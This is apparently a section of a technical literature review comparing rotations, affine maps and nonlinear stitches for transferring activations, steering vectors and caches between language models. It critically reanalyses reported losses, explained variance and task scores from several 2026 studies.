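Kotama and colleagues used ridge regression to fit affine stitches between Tulu-Pythia-6.9b and the recurrent model RWKV-4-Raven-7B, which share a tokenizer. They refitted the map for each test corpus, using about 40,000 of its tokens that they did not use for testing. With the first 5 layers of Pythia and the last 27 of RWKV, the perplexities on texts of 512 tokens correspond to these losses:

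| Test text | Source (Pythia) | Receiver (RWKV) | Affine stitch | Above source | Above receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 2.79 | 2.43 | 3.08 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Alpaca (instructions and answers) | 1.65 | 1.23 | 1.35 | −0.30 | 0.12 |

On Alpaca, the stitched model beats its source, partly because RWKV is the stronger model on this text and does most of the computation. The gap closed is therefore not meaningful here with the source as the reference. Both models were also trained on instruction data that overlaps with Alpaca, so these losses may be lower than on new text.

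The reverse stitch is far worse. With 5 layers of RWKV followed by 27 of Pythia, the affine stitch had a WikiText loss of at least 4.54 nats, or 1.76 above Pythia's own. As with Gemma, we can therefore infer little about an affine fit between two models from the fit in the opposite direction.

Two other recent experiments resemble affine stitching but measure something different. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, passed vectors through a partly nonlinear shared space and replaced only the vector at the last token. The receiver kept its own vectors for all earlier tokens, which makes the task much easier than full stitching. Their composed models chose the same next token as the receiver 72–88% of the time.

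Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to a receiver, Pythia-410M, and tested it on question answering. The map explained about 88% of the variance of the receiver's length-normalised vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. When the converted vectors replaced the receiver's own, the share of outputs containing the correct answer fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. The converted vectors were about 80 times too short because the map was fitted to normalised vectors, but rescaling them to the right length raised the share only to 0.8%. Reinserting the receiver's own vectors by the same procedure changed nothing, so the procedure did not cause the drop. The receiver could barely do the task even with its own vectors, so the experiment cannot show how much the map would increase the loss on ordinary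 text.

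## How close does a rotation come to the best linear map?

A rotation cannot fit its training data better than the best affine map, but only experiments can show how the two compare on other scores and on new data. In most published comparisons, a rotation, often with a scale factor, recovers over 80% of what an unrestricted linear map does, and sometimes it does better. None of the studies in this section measured the next-token loss of a stitched model, so nobody yet knows how many nats the restriction to rotations adds to that loss.

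### Word embeddings and image networks

Rotations were compared with other linear maps before today's language models existed, using word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that occur near it. Murphy and Brostow recount that Mikolov, Le and Sutskever linked the word embeddings of two languages by a linear map in 2013. In 2015 Xing and colleagues scaled all the vectors to the same length and required the map to be a rotation. Their rotation translated English words into Spanish more accurately than the unrestricted linear map. In 2018 Conneau and colleagues extended the method to languages without a bilingual dictionary.

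The reason lies in how the translation is looked up. The search picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the converted vector. If $x$ and $y$ both have length 1 and $R$ is a rotation, then

$$\lVert Rx-y\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(Rx,\,y),$$

so reducing the squared error is the same thing as raising the similarity that the search uses. A free map can also reduce the squared error by shrinking the vectors it predicts poorly, which does nothing for the search. Zhou and colleagues found the same split between reconstruction error and retrieval in language models.

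Csiszárik and colleagues used several classes of linear map to stitch together copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. As the first section described, direct matching broke the classifier at several layers where an affine map fitted to the task loss worked well. Reconstruction error therefore could not predict which stitch would work, and there is no reason to trust it more for comparing a rotation with an unconstrained map.

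### Nine copies of Pythia-70m

Models that differ only in their random seed are the most favourable case for a rotation. McCann used nine public copies of Pythia-70m, which has six layers and a width of 512, and compared the other eight with the first at seven points in the residual stream. He also trained a 104,000-parameter toy transformer several times on a bracket-matching task, so that he could inspect every weight.

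An SAE trained on one Pythia copy did poorly on the others. Its explained variance, averaged over the copies, ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across the seven points and was negative at every point from the end of the third layer onwards. A Procrustes fit on a single batch of activations raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99. These scores were highest in the middle layers and lowest at the input to the first layer, where the vectors vary in only a few directions. McCann's abstract gives a margin of 0.025 below the SAE's score on its own model without qualification, but in his detailed results that figure is for the toy model.

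One of McCann's controls limits what we can conclude from the recovery. He gave the toy model's SAE random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. Activations from another seed reached 0.976 to 0.990 after rotation, only slightly higher. McCann uses the control to show how badly unrotated transfer fails. But the random vectors contain no information about any text, so a rotation that only aligned the two models' high-variance directions, without matching tokens to their counterparts, might also score above 0.9.

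A stricter test is whether individual features are active on the same tokens. McCann ran the SAE on both models' activations and correlated each feature's strength across tokens. On Pythia the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 without the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 with it. Between 15% and 51% of features, depending on the layer, reached a correlation above 0.5. The rotation clearly makes the features' activity more similar, but most features still behave differently in the two models. McCann attributes the remaining difference to a smaller component that is not a rotation.

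McCann did not fit a free linear map, which would show how large that component is. He contrasts his result with the affine maps of Chen and colleagues, writing that the best map between seeds is orthogonal and not merely affine. His experiment can't support that claim because it has nothing to compare the rotation with. He also did not run a stitched model, so there is no next-token loss for any of these pairs.

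The toy model also shows that two networks can behave almost identically without being rotated copies of each other. McCann searched for the best alignment of the weights, allowing reordered attention heads and neurons as well as a rotation of the stream. The worst-matched weight matrix still had a mean squared difference of 0.26 to 0.30, against a threshold of 0.001 he had set beforehand. When he removed components one at a time, the damage in one network correlated with the damage in another at only 0.52 to 0.69.

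### Is the rotation uniformly random?

McCann's most striking claim is that the fitted rotations look like uniform random draws from all possible rotations. His first piece of evidence is their distance from the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector alone. For any orthogonal matrix of width $d$,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2 = 2d-2\operatorname{tr}R .$$

A uniformly random rotation has a trace close to zero, so its distance from the identity matrix should be about $\sqrt{2d}$, or 32.00 at a width of 512. The average over McCann's 56 rotations was 31.99. As a second piece of evidence, he compared the angles of their 28,672 pooled eigenvalues, which all lie on the unit circle because the matrices are orthogonal, with those of 5,120 eigenvalues from uniformly random rotations. In a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.0027, with a p-value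 of 1.000.

These tests can detect when two coordinate systems are still close to each other. McCann also fitted a rotation between an early and a final checkpoint of one training run, and its distance from the identity was 16.81. By the formula above, the average cosine of its eigenvalue angles is 0.72, compared with about zero for a random rotation.

The two tests cannot detect most other kinds of structure. For example, the matrix that moves every coordinate one place along and the last coordinate to the front would pass both, though it is not random. Its diagonal is all zeros, so its distance from the identity is exactly 32, and its 512 eigenvalues are spaced evenly around the circle. McCann rules out this example with a separate check. The nearest reordering of coordinates was 29.6 from the fitted rotation, about what one would get for a random matrix.

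More importantly, two models with no shared geometry would probably pass too. Shuffling the tokens before the fit would pair each vector with an unrelated one. The fit would still return an orthogonal matrix, and its eigenvalues would be spread around the circle in the same way, because nothing would tie one model's coordinates to the other's. McCann compared his matrices only with random rotations, but a shuffled fit would have been the informative control.

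The p-value is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the test assumes independent data points. The eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another, so they are spaced much more evenly than independent points. Two independent samples of those sizes would typically have a gap of about 0.013, five times the gap McCann found. He tried to address this by testing each rotation separately, but the dependence is between eigenvalues of the same matrix, so it remains.

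A random orientation is expected, because the residual stream has no preferred axes and nothing makes two random starts settle on the same ones. The eigenvalue test does not measure how well the rotation fits, which is the more interesting question.

### Decoder directions that match too well

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each Pythia copy and looked for matching decoder directions (the feature directions that an SAE adds up) without rotating them first. In the middle layers, at least 99% of the features had a partner with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. Earlier work on SAEs had taken such figures as evidence that models learn the same features. McCann's explanation for this puzzling match is that the decoders agree while the encoders, which read the activations, are in rotated coordinates.

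This can't be right if the rotation is uniformly random. Decoder directions lie in the same space as the activations they add up to, so if one model's activations are a rotated version of another's, a feature with direction $v$ in one model has direction $Rv$ in the other. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the cosine between $v$ and $Rv$ is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Each SAE had 4,096 features, so the best chance match would have a cosine of about 0.16. Conversely, if nearly all the decoder directions did coincide, a rotation that matched up the features would have to leave them roughly where they were, so it would be close to the identity.

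The most likely cause is the training of the SAEs. McCann took the Pythia activations for training and evaluating them from 256 sequences of 256 tokens, which gives about 65,000 vectors for a network with about 4.2 million weights. If all the SAEs started from the same random weights, and this little data barely moved the decoder directions, the directions would match at around 0.9 whatever models the SAEs were trained on. One could easily test this conjecture by comparing each direction with its starting value, or by rotating one copy's directions before looking for matches. If the features are shared, the cosines should be high after the rotation and near chance before it.

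This does not affect the Procrustes fit, which uses only the activations. But the decoder cosines are then no evidence that the copies share features, and the only remaining evidence is the modest correlations between feature strengths.

### Steering vectors without the rotation

McCann also moved steering vectors between seeds without rotating them. In the toy model, he found three regimes. These copies shared frozen input and output weights, which gives some directions of the stream the same position in every copy.

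- A vector that shifts the model's count of open brackets transferred cleanly, with 1.02 times its effect in the original model. The shared output weights for that count fix its direction.
- A vector that suppresses the "invalid sequence" signal transferred partially. It needed about four times the dose to have the same effect.
- A vector for the signal that marks closing brackets fell into the regime that McCann calls inverted. At a low dose it did nothing in its own model, but it cut accuracy by 0.18 in the others.

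On Pythia, where the copies share no weights, McCann tested vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and put all three in the inverted regime. That label is misleading because he measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the vector, which is never negative and has no direction. The transferred vectors changed the predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they did in their own model, but this doesn't mean that they pushed the opposite way. A random rotation wouldn't be expected to cause an opposite push either, because it would make the transferred vector unrelated to the receiver's own.

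The obvious remedy is to rotate the vector first. McCann recommends this in his summary on the forum LessWrong, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), but he lists the improvement as a prediction, and neither text reports a result for it.

### Rotation against ridge across model families

Murphy and Brostow made the comparison that McCann's study lacks. They grouped 17 language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3) by size and formed 56 directed pairs, with the source and receiver from different families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation and a ridge regression to the J-lens vectors of 6,000 words, then used each map to convert the vectors of 300 other words that shared no stem with the first 6,000. They added each converted vector to the receiver's residual stream and recorded how its predictions changed.

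They scored whether the intended word became the most probable of 2,500 candidates, and how closely the side effects on the other 2,499 words matched those of the receiver's own vector. For example, a push towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". To measure the match, they took the changes in the other words' log-probabilities, subtracted each row's and column's average, and computed the rank correlation with the changes that the receiver's own vector causes.

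| Score, across 56 pairs | Rotation | Whiten-rotate-recolour | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects, middle layers | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Side effects, late layers | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Intended word ranked first, middle layers | 95.5% | not reported | 91.7% |
| Rise in log-probability of intended word, late layers | 17.6 nats | not reported | 17.6 nats |

On the intended word, the rotation does at least as well as ridge, the unconstrained linear map, matching or beating it in 49 of the 56 pairs in the late layers. The receiver's own vector raised the intended word by 17.3 nats there, slightly less than either converted vector did, so this score is close to its ceiling and can't distinguish good maps from very good ones. Side effects are a more sensitive measure, and on these the rotation reaches 92% of ridge's correlation at both depths. A rotation fitted to shuffled words scores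 zero or below.

These maps carry J-lens vectors, which are averages over many contexts, whereas a stitch has to carry each token's full residual vector, including what is specific to its context. The closest Murphy and Brostow come to that case is a pair of maps fitted to words' average residual vectors. The side-effect correlation was 0.81 for the rotation and 0.89 for ridge, almost the same ratio as above. They did not run a stitched model or measure its next-token loss, and the log-probabilities above are changes under steering, not prediction errors on ordinary text.

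Ridge may also be better than it looks here. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, so 6,000 words give only about one and a half examples per unknown in each output coordinate. Murphy and Brostow chose the penalty by cross-validation, which prevents the worst overfitting, but ridge's lead could well grow with several times as many words. The rotation has half as many free values and would gain less from the extra words. Their "best linear map" is therefore the best one they could fit from those 6,000 words.

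### What the free map adds

The third column of the table is the most informative. Whiten-rotate-recolour closes about five-sixths of the gap between the rotation and ridge, although only its rotation is fitted to paired data. Murphy and Brostow credit the method to Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre's work on word embeddings.

So the two models' directions largely correspond, and the models differ mainly in how much their activations vary along each direction. Murphy and Brostow conclude that ridge gains from rescaling each axis and not from shear, where the axes are each model's directions of greatest variation rather than its coordinates. This result falls between the two views in the third section. The ordinary angles differ, which counts against a pure rotation, but the differences can be predicted from each model's variances.

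Murphy and Brostow also tested whether a few outlier coordinates could have produced the same gap. Removing the ten strongest directions from each model lowered the average cosine between the rotated vector and the receiver's own vector by 0.016. Whitening raised it by 0.095.

An exact rotation would also require steering to have the same side effects in both models, but when two models from different families were each steered with their own vector for the same word, the side effects correlated at only about 0.45.

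The ranking of the maps can depend on the steering strength. Murphy and Brostow carried vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, to make it name, for example, an elephant when shown a dog. When all the maps used the same strength, the model named the new object in 72% of tests with the rotation, 82% with whiten-rotate-recolour and 85% with ridge. When they set the strength separately for each map, using objects outside the test, the rotation reached 87% and ridge 84%. A steering comparison at a single strength may therefore reflect the choice of strength more than the maps. In transfers into the text input of the image generator SDXL, the maps kept their usual order, with 55% for the rotation, 60% for whiten-rotate-recolour and 66% for ridge.

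Between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text, the rotation had about 85% of ridge's effect in both directions. But both maps did poorly compared with the receiver's own vector. The rotation had 20–23% of that vector's effect and ridge had 23–27%, with both maps fitted on fewer than 600 class names.

Another test, by Murphy and Brostow, suggests that the rotation captures more than the words it was fitted to. They made vectors for seven character traits in four instruction-tuned models by averaging hidden states over whole replies, then moved the vectors between models with a rotation fitted only to isolated words. On average, the converted vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, with a confidence interval of 38% to 78%.

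### Passing hidden states between agents

Peng and colleagues report the largest advantage for a rotation over ridge, in a practical task that involves only one model. In their system, StateBridge, four copies of a model work on a problem in turn, as planner, critic, refiner and judge. Each copy passes on the final-layer states of the last 64 tokens of its message. The next copy takes input embeddings, which in Qwen3-4B are about 140 times shorter than final-layer states, so a map has to convert the states into embeddings. The system fits a new map for each message, using the embeddings of the same 64 tokens as targets. It then adjusts the lengths of the converted vectors and moves each one slightly towards the nearest word in the vocabulary.

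On Qwen3-4B, they replaced their whitened rotation with ridge regression and kept everything else:

| Task | Whitened rotation | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 82.3% | 63.6% |
| Average | 82.4% | 74.9% |

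Agents that exchanged ordinary text messages averaged 78.9%, so ridge did worse than sending no hidden states. These are task scores, and Peng and colleagues did not measure next-token loss.

They say the gap arises because a rotation keeps the distances between the original states and so transmits more information. They prove that ridge can only produce combinations of the 64 target embeddings, and that its output approaches the targets themselves as its penalty shrinks. The receiver then gets the same information as it would from the text.

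But by their own formulas, the whitened rotation has the same limitation. Qwen3-4B has a width of 2,560, and whitening 64 points in a space that large makes every pair of them equally far apart, so the distances that the rotation preserves are all the same. Three points, for example, always become an equilateral triangle. Whitening does this to both the final-layer states and the target embeddings, so a rotation (with reflections allowed) can match the two whitened sets exactly. Undoing the whitening of the targets then gives back the target embeddings. So if the fit uses one message at a time, as the equations describe, and the regularisation is small, both methods send something close to the embeddings of the last 64 tokens.

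Peng and colleagues' regularisation is small but nonzero, and repeated tokens complicate the argument, so the two methods may not send exactly the same thing. The 7.5-point difference is real for their system, but it probably comes more from how each method treats the small remainder, and from the two adjustments that follow, than from any geometry shared by the final layer and the embeddings. Sixty-four points are too few to draw conclusions about that geometry.

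### Numbers in text and in images

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) also compared the maps inside one model and got a much cleaner result. They gave Gemma4-12B-it sums and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99, written as text or shown as a picture. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they used gradient descent to find 22 directions in the stream at layer 43 that control the answer. Replacing a prompt's coordinates along those directions with another prompt's usually makes the model give the other prompt's answer.

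They then tested whether a change made in one condition works in another. A displacement is the difference between two answers' coordinates, such as the one that turns 52 into 71. They fitted maps from the displacements in text to those in images and back, and applied them to arithmetic expressions held out of the fit. The score is based on how often the model then wrote the complete target number, scaled so that a random set of 22 directions scores 0 and the receiving condition's own directions score 1.

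| Map between text and images, same operation | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the other condition's directions reused) | 0.532 |
| Scale only | 0.006 |
| Rotation | 0.718 |
| Rotation with one scale | 0.914 |
| Free linear map | 0.963 |

The single scale factor accounts for most of the gap between the plain rotation and the free map. Displacements are shorter in images than in text, and the fitted scales were about 0.65 from text to images and 1.28 in the other direction.

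Those scales also give a check on how good the rotation is. If the two sets of displacements had exactly the same shape, the scales would be reciprocals and multiply to 1. For addition they multiply to 0.82 and for subtraction to 0.84. With the formula for the best scale from the second section, this product works out as

$$s_{A\to B}\,s_{B\to A}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\sigma_k\right)^2}{\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2\,\sum_i\lVert y_i\rVert^2},$$

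which is the share of the squared length of the displacements that the scaled rotation explains. So a map that explains 82–84% of the displacements recovers 91% of their effect on the answer. The part that it misses matters less than its size suggests.

The rotations can also be chained. To get from addition in text to subtraction in images, Juan and colleagues combined a map that changes the format with one that changes the operation. The combined map scored 0.80, against 0.81 for a map fitted directly to that pair. Independent maps that only fit their own pairs would have accumulated errors. The shared shape also reflects more than the digit the model is about to write. Of the 22 directions, 13 have no direct influence on the choice between digits, yet after alignment those 13 alone were enough to identify the right number among 20 candidates 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

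The conditions in this experiment favoured a rotation. Both sets of vectors come from the same network, and Juan and colleagues chose the 22 directions because they control the answer. In 22 dimensions, an unrestricted linear map has only 484 free parameters, compared with 232 for a scaled rotation. Juan and colleagues did not measure next-token loss, and a stitch would have to map all 3,840 dimensions of the stream, not only the 22 that hold the answer to a sum.

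## Do MLP and autoencoder stitches recover what linear maps miss?

So far, nonlinear stitches have recovered little of what a well-fitted affine map misses. The main exception is a stitch from a recurrent model into a transformer, where an autoencoder did much better than an affine map on multiple-choice questions.

No experiment in this section compared the next-token loss of a rotation, an affine map and a nonlinear stitch on the same pair of models. Zhou and colleagues fitted all three to residual vectors but measured reconstruction error, retrieval and the effect of swapping one word's vector. Kotama and colleagues measured next-token loss for an autoencoder and an affine map but did not fit a rotation. The other comparisons cover attention caches, image classifiers and image generators, so they are indirect evidence about residual streams.

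### Three maps on 36 pairs of language models

Zhou and colleagues used single-language models in nine languages from Goldfish, a family of small transformers. Nine languages give 36 pairs, and they fitted maps in both directions for each pair. Every model has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 125 million parameters, so a rotation between two of them discards nothing. They had about 5,000 translated sentences per pair and kept a fifth for testing. The table gives average test scores at the final layer.

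| Map | Squared error | Retrieval among test sentences | Retrieval among all sentences | CKA with the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.258 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.713 |
| Rotation | 0.689 | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.713 |
| Affine | 0.439 | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.762 |
| MLP | 0.456 | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.760 |

The MLP was slightly worse than the affine map on all four measures. The formula for the gap closed is meant for next-token loss, but applying it to squared errors, with zero error as the reference, gives −4%. CKA does not change when one set of vectors is rotated, so it is the same with a rotation as with no map.

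Some of the affine map's lead over the rotation in squared error probably comes from its freedom to shrink its output. Zhou and colleagues fitted the rotation without a scale factor. Suppose that both models' vectors are about equally long and that, without a map, they point in unrelated directions. The error with no map is then the sum of the two average squared lengths, so each is about 1.13. The rotation lowers the error by 1.57, which is twice the average dot product between a rotated vector and its target, so that dot product is 0.78. The best scale would be $0.78/1.13 = 0.69$, and the error would fall to

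$$1.13 - \frac{0.78^2}{1.13} \approx 0.58 .$$

That is about two-fifths of the way from the rotation's 0.689 to the affine map's 0.439, so a single scale factor might explain a good part of the difference, though the assumptions are rough. The scale factor would not change retrieval, which ignores length.

These scores compare sentence vectors, each a weighted average over the sentence's tokens, whereas a stitch has to convert every token separately. Zhou and colleagues found that the models agree much less on individual translated words, with an average CKA of 0.36 compared with 0.76 for the sentence averages. Averaging could hide nonlinear differences between tokens that an MLP stitch might fit, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from an MLP in a stitched model.

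### How a larger class of maps can have a larger error

The best MLP of this size fits the training data at least as well as the best affine map, but it can still have a larger test error, for two reasons unrelated to the geometry of the two models.

One is the amount of data. For ordinary least squares with $n$ training examples and $p$ unknowns per output coordinate, the expected error on new data is roughly

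$$1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}$$

times the error of the best possible affine map, if the inputs are Gaussian. With about 4,000 sentences and 769 unknowns, that is 24% more. The ridge penalty, which Zhou and colleagues tuned on held-out sentences, reduces this excess. The MLP has twice as many parameters, about 1.18 million, and loses a tenth of its training sentences to the set that decides when to stop. Its weight decay, a similar penalty on large weights, stayed at one value.

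The other is the optimiser. The ridge solution is exact for any given penalty, whereas the MLP started from random weights and took at most about 11,000 small gradient steps with a batch size of 64. It had to learn the whole linear part of the map as well as any curvature, and training may have stopped before it matched the affine map.

Training errors would distinguish these explanations. If the MLP has the lower training error, it overfitted, and if it has the higher one, the optimiser fell short. The retrieval results hint at overfitting. When the pool grew to include the training sentences, accuracy fell by 11 points for the rotation, 15 for the affine map and 17 for the MLP. A map that fits its training targets too closely tends to send new sentences near those targets, which then compete with the right answer.

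The 0.017 difference in error is also no larger than the margin reported for each error value. The safest interpretation is that the MLP recovered nothing useful from these data that the affine map had missed.

Zhou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why neither the affine map nor the small MLP improved retrieval. They examined the rotation's errors at layer 8 for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The receiver's vectors occupy about 43 to 67 effective dimensions out of 768, while the errors spread over 147 to 246. Between 88% and 93% of the squared error lies outside the receiver's ten strongest directions. They conclude that the error has no concentrated structure for either map to fit.

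This argument rules out a fix that corrects only a few directions, but an affine map can correct all 768 dimensions at once, and errors that are spread out can still be predictable. At the final layer, the affine map removed 36% of the rotation's squared error, so part of that error was predictable. At layer 8, the errors are 79–93% as long as the receiver's own vectors, even though retrieval works best in the middle layers and finds 98% of French sentences at layer 8. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such errors may do no harm if they lie in directions the receiver doesn't use. Running a stitched model would test this.

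### Swapping one country for another

Zhou and colleagues use patching to test whether the maps preserve factual information. For example, they take the English model's vector at "France" in "The capital of France is", convert it, and replace the German model's vector for a different country with it. They do this at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last, with a separate map for each layer, and check whether "Paris" becomes more probable.

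The 30 countries give 870 ordered pairs per language. The rotation made the transferred answer more probable in 66–85% of cases, depending on the language. Patching in the target-language model's own vector for the other country succeeded in 76–98% of cases, which is the ceiling for any map. Random vectors with the source's mean and covariance succeeded in about 50% of cases, and English vectors without a map succeeded less often than that.

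The paper describes these results as flipping the prediction to the other capital, but the score counts a success whenever the log-probability of the transferred answer rises at all, even if the model's original answer remains the most probable. Zhou and colleagues also chose the starting layer separately for each language according to how well the rotation did, which favours the rotation. For German, the success rate was 85% with the chosen layer and 79.7% in a follow-up that fixed the start at layer 2. The lower rate is 64% of the way from the 48.5% achieved by random vectors to the ceiling of 97.6%.

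The follow-up tested the same rotations on seven kinds of fact, such as the country a city is in or the author of a book. The rotations beat random vectors on all seven, by 14 to 48 points. The random baseline was not always about 50%. On continents, random vectors succeeded only 5% of the time and the rotation 53%, so a raw score near 50% can match the baseline for one kind of fact and be far above it for another.

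The affine map did worse, and the paper leaves it out of the main results. The map made the patched vector so long that the German model raised the probability of both capitals, and often raised that of the original capital more. A stricter score, the rise for the transferred capital minus the rise for the original one, was negative.

The affine map probably fails because Zhou and colleagues fitted the maps to sentence averages, which vary less than the single tokens they were used on. A single token's vector can therefore lie far out in a direction that barely varied in the fitting data. An affine map may stretch that direction greatly, whereas a rotation preserves length. The affine map might do much better if it were fitted to single tokens, so its failure here does not show that the two models' angles agree.

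An MLP could have the same problem, but the patching results do not include one. Patching also differs from stitching, because it replaces one token's vector at many layers and keeps the receiver's own vectors everywhere else. Zhou and colleagues mention a preliminary bilingual system, stitched from two Goldfish models, that came close to a model trained on both languages, but they give no figures.

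### An autoencoder between a recurrent model and a transformer

Kotama and colleagues tested how much the nonlinearity of their autoencoder stitch adds by also fitting affine maps between the recurrent model RWKV and the transformer Pythia, using ridge regression at five layers. They fitted the maps on 50,400 tokens from Alpaca, the source of the autoencoder's training text, and scored both stitches on another 50,400.

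| Explained variance | RWKV → Pythia | Pythia → RWKV |
|---|---|---|
| Affine map | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| Autoencoder | 0.558 | 0.576 |

The autoencoder removes 14% of the variance that the affine map leaves unexplained in the first direction and 9% in the second. Part of this gain may come from differences in the data used. The autoencoder was trained on about 232,000 token positions, while the affine map was fitted on 50,400 tokens with 4,097 unknowns per output. By the formula above, the affine map's error is therefore about 9% higher than that of the best possible affine map. Correcting for this would raise the affine map's scores to about 0.53 and 0.57, and cut the autoencoder's lead to about 0.03 in one direction and almost nothing in the other. Kotama and colleagues also used data overlapping with the test tokens to set the autoencoder's learning rate and choose which version to keep.

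A second check measures how nonlinear the trained autoencoder is by fitting an affine map to imitate its output. The affine map explains 87% of the output's variance from RWKV to Pythia and 88% in the other direction, so the autoencoder is mostly a linear map with a moderate nonlinear correction.

In a third check, Kotama and colleagues turned down the nonlinear branches inside the trained autoencoder. With the branches fully off, the average explained variance fell to −0.41 and −0.30, and multiple-choice accuracy dropped by 11 to 40 points. This shows that the trained autoencoder relies on the branches, but not that a stitch needs them, because the linear parts had trained together with the branches and depended on them. A freshly fitted affine map reached an explained variance of about 0.5, so Kotama and colleagues decline to conclude that joining different families requires nonlinearity.

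The autoencoder also loses information for reasons unrelated to the difference between the two models. When it encodes and decodes a single model's vectors, it explains only 71% of the variance for Pythia and 70% for RWKV, averaged over all layers. An affine map from a model to itself could be the identity, which loses nothing. Kotama and colleagues cannot say whether the loss comes from the training noise, the encoder, the decoder or the normalisation between them. An affine path alongside the autoencoder, as in the gated design, might avoid this loss.

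### Large gains on questions, in one direction only

The results are very different for multiple-choice accuracy. Kotama and colleagues put both kinds of stitch into the joined models and compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer option. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing would score about 25%, Pythia alone scores 65.3% and RWKV alone 61.8%.

| Source layers before the cut | RWKV → Pythia, affine | RWKV → Pythia, autoencoder | Pythia → RWKV, affine | Pythia → RWKV, autoencoder |
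|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.9% | 59.6% | 60.2% | 62.2% |
| 9 | 43.1% | 59.0% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| 17 | 34.8% | 48.6% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| 25 | 39.4% | 47.0% | 59.2% | 59.6% |

From RWKV to Pythia, the autoencoder stitch beats the affine stitch by 8 to 18 points on ARC-Easy and by 8 to 23 points on SciQ, a second science set. With five source layers, it closes 76% of the accuracy gap between the affine stitch and Pythia on ARC-Easy, and 70% on SciQ. From Pythia to RWKV, the two stitches are within 3.4 points of each other in all eight comparisons, and each is ahead in some.

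Explained variance did not predict how much the autoencoder would improve the answers. The autoencoder's lead over the affine map on that measure was 0.07 in the first direction and 0.04 in the second, but only the first made a large difference to the answers. Pythia's later layers may depend on residual-stream directions that contribute little to the variance and that the affine map gets wrong. The data fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the stitches also differ in their training objective, regularisation and amount of data. The autoencoder was trained on about six times as many token positions as the affine maps in these joined models. Fitting an affine map to the larger sample would be an easy way to test how much of the gain comes from nonlinearity.

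### Next-token loss on familiar and unfamiliar text

Kotama and colleagues also report perplexity, from which we get the only next-token losses in this section. The table lists their figures converted to nats, with the gap closed measured against the receiver's own loss. All the stitches use five source layers. The texts are 512 tokens long, except in the third row, where they are 2,048.

| Stitch and test text | Receiver alone | Affine | Autoencoder | Gap closed |
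|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia → RWKV, Alpaca | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2% |
| Pythia → RWKV, WikiText | 2.43 | 3.08 | 3.81 | −112% |
| Pythia → RWKV, WikiText, longer texts | 2.11 | 2.76 | 3.55 | −123% |
| RWKV → Pythia, WikiText | 2.79 | 4.54 or more | 4.54 | 0% or more |

On Alpaca, where the autoencoder was trained, it closes about 2% of the gap from Pythia to RWKV. The two perplexities are rounded to 3.86 and 3.85, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 4%. The autoencoder has 268.5 million parameters but improved very little on one affine map.

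On WikiText, the autoencoder's loss is 0.73 nats higher than the affine map's. The comparison is unequal because Kotama and colleagues refitted the affine map on WikiText but trained the autoencoder only on Alpaca. The negative gap closed therefore mostly reflects the autoencoder's unfamiliarity with the text. Fitting an affine map on Alpaca and testing it on WikiText would show whether nonlinear stitches perform worse on new text than linear ones. Text length doesn't explain the poor result, since the autoencoder's loss fell by about 0.26 nats on the longer texts.

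From RWKV to Pythia, the affine map did no better than the autoencoder at any cut or text length, although it had the advantage of being fitted to WikiText. This agrees with the multiple-choice results and is the best sign in these experiments that an affine map between two language models can miss something a nonlinear stitch finds. But both stitches work badly on WikiText, where the autoencoder's loss is 1.76 nats above that of Pythia alone, compared with 0.21 nats on Alpaca.

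A rotation would be easy to add to this experiment because the two models have the same width and tokenizer, and Kotama and colleagues already standardise the vectors. Fitting it on the tokens they used for the affine maps would give all three losses on the same pair of models.

### Stitches between attention caches

Behnam and colleagues compared five kinds of stitch on the same pair of models, but they stitched key-value caches and scored generated text. Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B reads a prompt, the stitch converts its cache, and Llama-3.2-Instruct-1B writes the answer. They tested on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, and scored answers by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with a reference answer.

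| Stitch | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Linear | 64.38 |
| MLP | 64.83 |
| Convolution over neighbouring tokens | 63.86 |
| Narrow hidden layer with normalisation | 63.37 |
| Linear path plus gated nonlinear branch | 66.99 |

The plain MLP beat the linear stitch by only 0.45 points. The other nonlinear design without a linear path, which has a narrow hidden layer, did worse than the linear stitch, as did the convolution, which is linear but mixes neighbouring tokens. The gated design gained 2.6 points. The claim in the paper's main text that linear maps degrade sharply is stronger than these scores support.

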